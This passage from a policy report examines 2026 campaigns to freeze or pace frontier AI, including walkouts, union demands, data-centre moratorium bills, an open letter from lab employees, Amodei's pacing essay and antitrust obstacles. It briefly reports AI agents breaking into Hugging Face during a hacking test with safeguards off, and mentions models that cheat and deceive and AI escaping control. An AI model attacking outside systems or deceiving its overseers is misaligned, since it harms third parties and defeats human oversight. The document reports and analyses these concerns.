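The group's timetable also fits its slogan badly. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* sets aside 2027 for building a coalition and 2028 for getting politicians to endorse the three aims before the election. A new president and Congress would then pass a law in 2029, with binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. This schedule is realistic about Congress and may be soon enough for someone worried about data centres, but it is too late for anyone who shares Amodei's fear of a destructive swarm of agents within a year.

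Irreplaceable takes the word "freeze" from the campaign against nuclear weapons that drew about a million people to New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982. Garrison Lovely writes in The Nation's *Freeze AI!* that the AI movement should copy that campaign. In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year her allies put the idea to voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, where it won 59% in areas that Ronald Reagan carried. Later ballots covered about a third of the American electorate, and the freeze won nearly all of them.

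Lovely credits this success to a simple demand that was addressed to both superpowers and appealed to people in both parties. Freeze AI Now's demand is also simple and may have some of the same bipartisan appeal, but its plan ends in an American law, not an agreement with a rival. The demand is also vaguer, because it is harder to agree on what an AI freeze would cover than on what a nuclear test is.

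The Irreplaceable website claims that after the 1982 march, Washington and Moscow "stepped back from the brink". They did eventually, but they never adopted the freeze, and they did not sign their first treaty eliminating a whole class of nuclear missiles until 1987. If the precedent holds, a freeze movement can change what politicians are willing to negotiate without winning the freeze itself.

### Why people walked out

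The reasons varied from place to place. At Florida A&M University, students organising with the racial justice group Dream Defenders were concerned about AI surveillance of people and their communities. One told WTXL that AI, rather than recruiters, was rejecting job applicants, and mentioned the lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applications.

The organiser at the Colorado School of Mines, an environmental engineering student, told Denver7 that classmates used AI to cheat on tests and homework, and that employers did not seem to want students who had spent four years learning to code. Later that day protesters in Denver rallied outside the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity, and demanded a statewide moratorium on data centres.

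Democracy came up most directly in San Francisco, where one sign read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech". It was also a planned topic in Boston, along with jobs, the environment and public safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). At the Boston rally, the president of the Massachusetts Teachers Association demanded "educators, not ed-tech", which is about classrooms and has little to do with frontier models.

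AI in schools has since become a separate dispute. On 11 November parents, pupils and teachers protested against AI in classrooms outside Google's New York headquarters and in six other cities, as Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes. New York City has imposed a one-year ban on generative AI for many elementary and middle school pupils, and a coalition of parents wants a two-year pause for all pupils. A week before the protest, Google had announced that its AI tools for schools would be off unless administrators turned them on. Those tools include Google Search, so schools that obey the city's rule would lose the search engine. Companies have built AI into so many ordinary products that even a narrow ban is hard to apply.

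That same month, nearly 200 students walked out of an arts school in New Haven, Connecticut, after the school used AI to make a poster celebrating one of them. They were angry about AI companies training on people's art and about data centres' water use, according to WSHU's *New Haven students walk out over AI* (2026). About eight times as many people joined the walkout as came to OpenAI's office on 20 October. Leaving school is easier than crossing a city to protest, but the students also had someone nearby to be angry with, who could change something they objected to.

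A freeze would help with some of these complaints much more than with others.

| Reason | What a freeze on new models would do | What a data-centre moratorium would do |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Stop future models from taking over more tasks; employers could still use current ones | Limit how much AI employers can run, and probably raise its price |
| Surveillance and automated hiring | Very little, since existing software can do both | Very little |
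| Schooling | Very little, since pupils already use current chatbots | Very little |
| Electricity, water and climate | Reduce the power needed for training | Prevent new sites from adding to demand |
| Democracy | Give Congress time, and give companies a reason to accept new rules | The same, but with less pressure on companies that already have enough chips |
| Safety | Prevent more dangerous models, if it covers every leading developer | Delay them |

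### Is AI already taking jobs?

*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate's labour committee (HELP), warned that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, around 60% of the country's total. The staff got this number by having ChatGPT estimate how much of each occupation machines could take over. The figure is therefore a chatbot's guess about what is technically possible, which employers often take years to put into practice.

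The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen have better evidence, from payroll records, on employment in jobs that AI can largely do, such as programming and customer service. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This supports the Colorado students, who are about to enter that market, but as the title makes clear, it does not support a prediction that most jobs are about to disappear.

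Even the gap for young workers may have other causes. Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and beginners are usually the first to suffer when hiring stops. The three economists tried to allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that hit a whole company but not those that hit only its programmers.

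However, a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records, found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours, even in exposed occupations. Their data end in 2024, before companies had good agents. A more recent study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. If most of the extra code never reaches a customer, employers have less reason to think AI can replace the people who turn code into products.

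The damage to employment so far seems real but concentrated among young workers. The models that caused it are already on sale, and a freeze would not withdraw them. The jobs argument for a freeze therefore depends on what later models will do, which nobody can predict from payroll records. A supporter could reasonably say that it is better to write rules for retraining and unemployment before larger losses occur.

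### What the unions want

In April 2026, the leaders of several large American unions appeared with Sanders and backed his call to pause AI development until workers had an adequate safety net, according to an Axios report cited by Futurism. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, called the race to advance AI "reckless and dangerous". Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted the working class to get its fair share.

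Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers asked Congress and the administration to make sure that people stay in charge. Her union has taken $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which could make it less critical of those companies, but Weingarten still spoke at the event. The union also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, as did the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, PauseAI and conservative groups such as the Institute for Family Studies.

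Unions ask for much narrower limits on AI in contract talks. When about 2,400 therapists at the Californian health company Kaiser Permanente went on strike for a day, they wanted their contract to say that AI may help with paperwork but may not do a therapist's work. About 23,000 nurses joined them in sympathy. Therapists in southern California already have such a clause, according to KTVU's *Thousands of Kaiser nurses, therapists walk off job in one-day strike*, but Kaiser told those in the north that it wanted flexibility. The company denies that AI makes decisions about care and says it has doubled its mental health staff in ten years.

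One of the therapists' complaints was about an app that replaces a 15-minute call with a few yes-or-no questions. Software could have done that in the 1990s, so freezing frontier development would not affect the app. The contract clause might, if Kaiser counted the app as AI.

National Nurses United has gone further in opposing AI than most unions, many of which accept it if workers help decide how to use it. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces the union's leaders' distrust of hospital software to the electronic health records that Kaiser introduced in 2004. The systems began to recommend staffing levels and discharge times, which nurses and their colleagues had previously worked out by talking to one another. The union says that newer AI tools raise false alarms, miss things a nurse would notice and give worse results for patients from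 underserved communities. It does not rule out that AI could help its members.

In the summer of 2026, Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 veteran nurses, months after a strike had won contract protections against automation. *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI takeover* (2026) reports that AI-powered software replaced the nurses and that a member of the union's executive committee called this a violation of the contract. Cases like this help explain why a nurses' union would join a walkout against AI in general. If an employer can ignore a clause and leave the union to argue about it for months, stopping the technology before it reaches the workplace looks more attractive.

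### How fewer data centres would slow frontier AI

A data-centre moratorium would cap the computing power available to all the companies it covered. Every chip needs electricity and cooling, and an existing building has a fixed supply of both. Once a company has filled its buildings, it can add chips only by building or extending a site.

The cap would be high because existing data centres are already very large. A typical AI data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). That is roughly 120 megawatts, enough for some 85,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. At half their top rated speed, these chips would perform 10^25 operations in about 32 hours. One typical data centre that is already running could therefore train a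 model with that much computation, which is enough for Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence to pause it.

Companies would also choose how to use their existing data centres. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and a company that expected to win the race with its next model would probably ration its customers first, so frontier training might be the last thing to slow down. More efficient training methods would also reduce the cap's effect. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's researchers estimate, a data centre could train a model next year that would need three such data centres today.

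A moratorium could create an overhang too, since chip factories would keep running and companies could store the chips or install them abroad.

Meeting residents' demands can also work against the aim of slowing AI. Residents often object to a data centre because of noise, water or bills, and companies can fix some of these problems by spending money. In March 2026 Donald Trump got several large technology companies to promise to develop their own power generation. If they keep the promise, household bills may rise less, but the companies will also have removed one of the main obstacles to building faster, which would leave people who fear superintelligence worse off than before.

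### The bill to stop construction

Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on 25 March 2026. More than 230 organisations had asked Congress for such a moratorium the previous December, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill*. Progressive Secretary's letter-writing appeal, *Tell Congress to pass the “Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act”*, lists the bill as S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House.

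The bill would impose a moratorium on "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", as quoted in WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. The rest of the phrase suggests that "upgrading" covers only new projects, which would let companies keep replacing old chips with faster ones in existing buildings. If it also covers those replacements, companies would lose the easiest way around the moratorium.

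The moratorium would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that explicitly lifted it. New data centres would have to avoid raising consumers' bills, harming the environment or worsening climate change. WIBC reports that the legislation would also cover federal oversight of AI, jobs lost to automation, and union labour on construction sites. The union labour requirement offers something to building workers, who have the most to lose from a halt.

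The climate condition, read strictly, could be almost impossible to meet, because nearly any large new user of electricity causes some emissions. Some supporters might not mind that. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch said after the bill's introduction that it had "yet to be determined if – not how" the industry could ever operate safely. He sees a moratorium partly as a way to find out whether the country should have data centres at all.

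The Los Angeles Times gave the bill little chance of passing either chamber, and most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China". The proposal has gained some support since then. On 17 November, two weeks after the midterm elections, leading and newly elected House Democrats called for a national moratorium, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

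### What a city or a state can do

In 2025 a developer asked St. Charles, a city near St. Louis, for permission to build a data centre on about 440 acres, under the code name Project Cumulus, but would not name the company that would use it. The site was close to wells that supply the city's drinking water. Residents filled council meetings to complain about the water, the power demand and the secrecy, and the developer withdrew its application. In August the council voted for a one-year moratorium on new data-centre applications so that the city could write rules for data centres.

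The residents of St. Charles got most of what they wanted within a few weeks, far faster than anyone campaigning about frontier AI. They were opposing a single project, the council could reject it, and their complaint did not depend on any opinion about AI. But their success probably had almost no effect on AI, because the company could look for land in the next county.

Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a gathering in Virginia of nearly 200 activists, both Republicans and Democrats, who opposed data centres for their environmental and social effects. Some local governments have chosen milder measures than a moratorium. According to an official of the National League of Cities cited in *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), cities have been updating their zoning rules to suit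 the size of data centres, and some counties have changed their rules on water use.

A state can also regulate data centres through the electricity grid. Texas, which generally welcomes them, passed a law in 2025 for new users of 75 megawatts or more. They must pay for a study before they connect, disclose whether they have made the same request elsewhere in the state, and accept that the grid operator can cut them off in an emergency. The law discourages speculative requests and protects households from blackouts. However, controls on grid connections may not affect a company that has its own gas turbines.

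### Are the electricity and water complaints justified?

Data centres used about 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expected their share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The effect on household bills seems to depend on whether the local grid has room for the extra demand. The independent monitor of PJM, which operates the grid in a region stretching from New Jersey to Illinois, blamed data centres for $9.3 billion in extra costs for guaranteed capacity in 2025–26, which customers eventually pay. But researchers at the laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024 average prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, because more customers were sharing the cost of the same wires.

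Data centres' national water use is less worrying than protest signs suggest. American data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, less than US public water systems supply in half a day. The power plants that supply their electricity use a good deal more. A data centre could still cause a serious problem for a small town with one set of wells, which is a good reason for local water rules but a weaker one for a national moratorium.

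### If companies build elsewhere

Opponents of a moratorium argue that construction would move elsewhere. This is clearly true if a single city imposes one, which is the best argument for a national bill over a local one. A national moratorium would push construction abroad, where OpenAI already has partners building a very large site in Abu Dhabi. Supporters can reply that moving takes years, that chips need American export licences for many destinations, and that a delay is what they asked for. But American inspectors would find it harder to visit a site in the Gulf, so the delay that safety campaigners want might also reduce oversight.

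The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and take billions from local budgets. It claims that data centres supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023 and produced $162 billion in tax revenue. Those figures are for existing data centres, which the bill would leave open. Finished data centres employ few people for their size, and estimates of jobs "supported" usually include those at suppliers and at the shops where employees spend their wages.

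The tax argument is stronger in some places than in others. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, gets more than a third of its general revenue from them. Without new ones, a county like it would have to raise other taxes or spend less than planned. Supporters of a moratorium answer that more than 30 states give data centres tax breaks, so the public partly pays for the revenue it receives. A county could reply that the state gives the tax break while the county gets the property tax, which may be why local officials and their state legislators often disagree about data centres.

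The coalition also says a moratorium would slow telehealth, banking and online shopping. The bill applies only to AI data centres, so the risk to these services depends on how well inspectors could tell AI data centres from others. Many buildings contain computers for both AI and other work, and a company would have an incentive to describe a new site as ordinary cloud storage.

Neither a freeze nor a moratorium would affect AI already in use, such as the school chatbot, the hiring software and the screening app, and supporters have most trouble answering this objection. Irreplaceable's answer is that the freeze would last until the public had a say in how companies use AI, so companies would have to accept rules on use before it ended. That could work if they wanted to build new models badly enough. But they might instead wait for a friendlier Congress while earning money from their existing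 models. New York's limit on AI in schools and the therapists' clause in southern California both deal with existing systems, and neither had to wait for a freeze.

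## The AI companies' own employees and leaders

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only for the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. By September the head of Anthropic was calling for an actual slowdown, and several rivals had publicly agreed with him. Critics suspected that a few large companies wanted permission to stop competing.

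### What the employees asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* asks Washington, in a single sentence, to support an international effort to build the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says "automated" because the signatories' main worry is AI that does AI research. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to this, and that capabilities might then improve faster than people can understand or control them. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories don't specify any tools, though chip tracking and inspections of training runs would be obvious candidates.

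Some reporters missed the distinction between wanting to be able to slow AI development and wanting to slow it now. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that top staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The distinction is a large part of why so many people could sign the open letter. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that someone who thinks a slowdown would be premature can still want it to be possible.

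The signatories' comments differ widely. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Leo Gao of OpenAI compares automated AI research to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and says companies must coordinate to slow down for people to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll can imagine urgently needing an indefinite ban.

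Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the signatories were still softening the message. He said experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, someone would close it immediately, and nobody would begin a joint statement by mentioning how it could improve commutes. He also thought "security measures" would be useless against a superintelligence that was improving itself.

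Mowshowitz replies that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct. But because the request is ambiguous, a government could spend five years studying how to track chips and say that it had done what the employees asked.

### Who signed, and which companies agreed

The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more employees signed later. On the first evening, the AI researcher Andrew Trask searched the letter's website for company names and compared the results with staff numbers on LinkedIn. His rough figures, which Mowshowitz reproduces, show large differences between companies in the share of staff who signed.

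| Company | Signatures, 28 July | Share of staff | Some senior signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment |

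Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, also signed. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left in 2024, as another signatory. The most noticeable absence was Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI and now SpaceXAI.

About 4% of the staff at the three companies in the table had signed by that evening. Many of the others work in sales or administration and may not have seen the letter in time, so the lack of a signature doesn't imply disagreement. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. The signatories' seniority is more informative than their number, because a chief scientist who warns that AI may escape control is talking about work he directs.

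OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* quotes both statements. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was less urgent, writing that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Amodei signed the letter, but neither Mowshowitz nor The Decoder lists Altman among the signatories. According to Axios, Altman told reporters the next day that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. He presented pacing as something his company was already working on with the government. His account also makes the letter look less like a revolt by employees, since at least one employer influenced the text.

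### The employees who resigned

A few people went further than signing and left their jobs. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth as a result. OpenAI later dropped the requirement. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. He moved to Anthropic and signed the letter of July 2026.

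Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". NDTV reported that month that he had left before his equity vested.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the risk at more than 10% within ten years, but he stayed at the company. The two men apparently agree that the danger is serious but disagree about what an employee should do. An employee who stays may be able to make a dangerous model safer, while one who leaves can speak freely and stops contributing to the race, although the company can hire a replacement.

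### Amodei's September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation. In it, he called for companies to improve their models more slowly. In June he had proposed mandatory tests of the most capable models and a government agency that could block dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

His reasons were the growing part that AI plays in building AI, which he thought should proceed "very carefully, if at all", and the attack on Hugging Face. He told every frontier company to behave as though the attack had been its own. His plan had three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

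1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits them permanently. They report incidents and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They could limit training compute, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. The law firm also describes a checkpoint, where a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before further development.
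3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies negotiate with authoritarian governments, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* counts four levels of ambition in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei would prefer regulation that binds every American frontier company. But laws take time, so he also wants companies to start setting voluntary standards, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

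Amodei hoped that slowing down would give researchers "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. They would use the time to improve alignment, study what happens inside the models, and test them more thoroughly. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine" for this research. Companies would also learn to run their training and safeguards with fewer mistakes.

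This is a better plan for using the time than anyone had in 2023, because researchers can now study models that cheat and deceive. But Amodei does not explain why a year or two would be enough, or how anyone would tell if it wasn't. He also does not explain his forecast of a destructive swarm within 6 to 12 months. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that the agents in July were taking a test of hacking ability with safeguards deliberately switched off, and that Amodei's essay gives no steps leading from that test to a swarm that takes over the internet.

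The speed limit would also be hard to check. The New Indian Express observes that, from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, so the first step matters more than it might appear to, but they would have to be at the right data centre.

### How Altman, Hassabis, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang responded

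Several heads of rival companies supported Amodei within two days, though not all on the same points. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. A day later he said companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hassabis thought the essay's direction was right but its details needed work. He recommended his own plan for a standards body, which would design tests and work with federal agencies on those concerning national security.

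Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's main worry, because companies can use unreleased models to build the next ones.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will not buy a dangerous product. He distinguished between refusing to build better cars and refusing to sell faster ones until they are safe. The incentive argument works well when the customer suffers the harm, but less well for the attack on Hugging Face, which was not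 a customer in that test and could not have protected itself by buying a different model.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had not answered the essay by 14 September. The week before, he had said that AI companies were stressing security because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. He had earlier accused Amodei of believing that only he can build AI safely and therefore wanting to control the whole industry. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie". Huang has an interest of his own, since Nvidia sells AI chips and would probably sell them more slowly if AI development slowed.

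President Trump rejected a slowdown within days.

### Who would profit from a slower race

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". He said that if they fear superintelligence, they can simply agree not to build it, and that making that conditional on their preferred regulation looks like blackmail. Yet he also called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. His advice is hard to follow because a company that stopped alone would expect its rivals to overtake it, and companies that stopped together would be acting roughly like the cartel he accuses them of wanting.

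Economists have long suspected regulatory capture. George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Bruce Yandle later gave the example of laws against Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they could sell more. Il Foglio says Amodei is both the preacher and the bootlegger. Anthropic accepts a burden voluntarily, and gains an advantage if the state then imposes it on competitors who find it harder to bear.

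Smaller companies have made similar complaints. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, called the proposal "a cartel by any other name". The French company Mistral said that some established firms were pushing for regulation designed to favour them.

Anthropic can reply that its proposed rules would exempt most small companies. Its June framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them, according to Lawfare. One reason might be that a startup hoping to challenge Anthropic has to plan for rules that would apply to it once it grew.

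A limit on the pace of progress would also protect the leading company, even if startups were exempt. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on a measure of capability, a rival's scores 90, and the rules let each improve by 10 points a year. The leader stays 10 points ahead for as long as the rules last. If the rules instead capped capability at 110 for everyone, the rival could catch up within two years. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".

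Critics also distrust the proposed evaluators of AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that METR, which Amodei suggests as an evaluator, gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that grant-maker, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. The connection is indirect, and METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. This seems more worrying, because an evaluator with a contract that large has a reason not to upset its client, as credit-rating agencies had before the 2008 financial crisis.

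### The share listing and the cost of training

Anthropic was about to go public when Amodei published his essay. According to Clubic, Anthropic and OpenAI had filed confidential papers over the summer, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives Anthropic's value at listing as about $1.5 trillion and tells readers they are "not cynical enough".

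The cynics disagree about the motive. Trent thinks warnings of extinction work as advertising, presumably because a product that could end the world must be powerful. Others think Anthropic wants protection from competitors so that its lead looks safe to investors. But if Amodei had stayed silent until after the sale, critics could have accused him of hiding the danger from buyers. The timing is weak evidence for any one motive because it fits so many.

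A joint slowdown might also save the companies money, which is a plausible motive for supporting one but probably not a decisive one. Frontier models are expensive to train, and a company that skips one risks losing customers to a rival with a better model. If every company skips one, they can all save that money and keep their customers. This would improve profits just as investors began to examine them. But investors value these companies largely for their expected growth, which depends on new models, and a company that has rented chips on a multi-year contract must pay for them whether or not it trains anything.

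### How to tell sincerity from self-interest

Motives matter less if the proposal is good for other reasons, but they still affect how much governments should trust the companies' own account of the danger. Some evidence would help distinguish between the two explanations.

The best evidence would be sacrifices that rivals do not match. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, and in November he announced a delay to the company's next model. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and that events sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A voluntary delay can look the same as one caused by a chip shortage or a failed experiment. An evaluator inside the company could confirm that it had been ready to train and chose to wait.

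Another useful piece of evidence is which rules a company supports when the details hurt it. Anthropic says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress should not override state AI laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. A company that only wanted cheap, uniform rules would probably accept a weaker federal law. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but not conclusively, because differing state laws also burden small competitors. Support for a cap on capability that let rivals catch up, or for evaluators chosen and paid by the government, would be more convincing.

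Amodei's motives are hard to judge from his record. In 2023, Anthropic trailed OpenAI and a pause at the level of GPT-4 would have helped it catch up, but Amodei thought a pause made little sense. This counts against the idea that he supports whatever benefits his company. Sceptics can answer that he began to favour slowing down once Anthropic had a lead to protect. His earlier opposition and later support also fit his own explanation, that the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying at length.

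The employees' sincerity is easier to judge than the companies'. Most signatories of the July letter risked little, and many presumably hold shares in their employers. But Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth, and Coxon left before his shares vested, so greed is a poor explanation for their actions. Their sincerity shows that some of the fear inside the companies they left is real, but not that the companies themselves are sincere. Karpf thinks that even if Amodei is sincere, that is no reason to let the industry police itself.

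### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

American competition law forbids many of the agreements that a coordinated slowdown would need. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between businesses that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, or *per se*, including those between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. They judge others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

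A bare promise by rivals to improve their models more slowly could count as a restriction on output, according to Holland & Knight. If a court took that view, a good safety argument would probably not make the promise legal. The Supreme Court has rejected appeals to good causes before. In 1978 it struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1990 it ruled against a boycott by lawyers who wanted better pay for defending the poor.

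The wording of an agreement can therefore determine whether it is legal. Companies that jointly fund safety research and choose their own release dates face much less antitrust risk than companies that promise to slow down together. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the AI companies had trapped themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety tests and let any delay follow from those. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end and that the law protects restrictions necessary to a legitimate joint project.

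Competition law can also protect safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. Such cases show why officials are wary of letting competitors settle safety standards in private, since the companies can easily end up agreeing to do no more than the minimum.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to restrain development and argue that subscribers will get less for their money. They accept that any company may slow down on its own. The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking ‘safer AI’* compares a company that does so to a carmaker that adds a safety feature before releasing its next model,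 and the alleged agreement to four carmakers agreeing not to build faster cars.

The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, but asking the government to act is usually a weak basis for an antitrust case, because American courts protect petitioning even by competitors who would gain from the result. The replies to Amodei's essay help the plaintiffs more, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that the executives had made an agreement and didn't just share an opinion. If the case gets as far as exchanging internal documents, those might also reveal something about the companies' motives.

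### Proposed ways round the problem

Amodei suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver to let companies discuss limits on the pace of development. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

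Officials of both parties doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their remarks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, promised a meeting to any frontier company with a concrete concern.

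Several milder options already exist:

- A company can ask the Justice Department for a *business review*, in which the department states whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement. The answer does not bind private plaintiffs, so it would not prevent a lawsuit like the one in California.
- The agencies could issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured competitors that they could share technical information about threats. AI companies could share details of misbehaving agents in the same way, but that statement does not settle whether they may agree on release dates or the pace of development.
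- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects partial protection. A promise to do less research is an odd fit for a law meant to encourage it.
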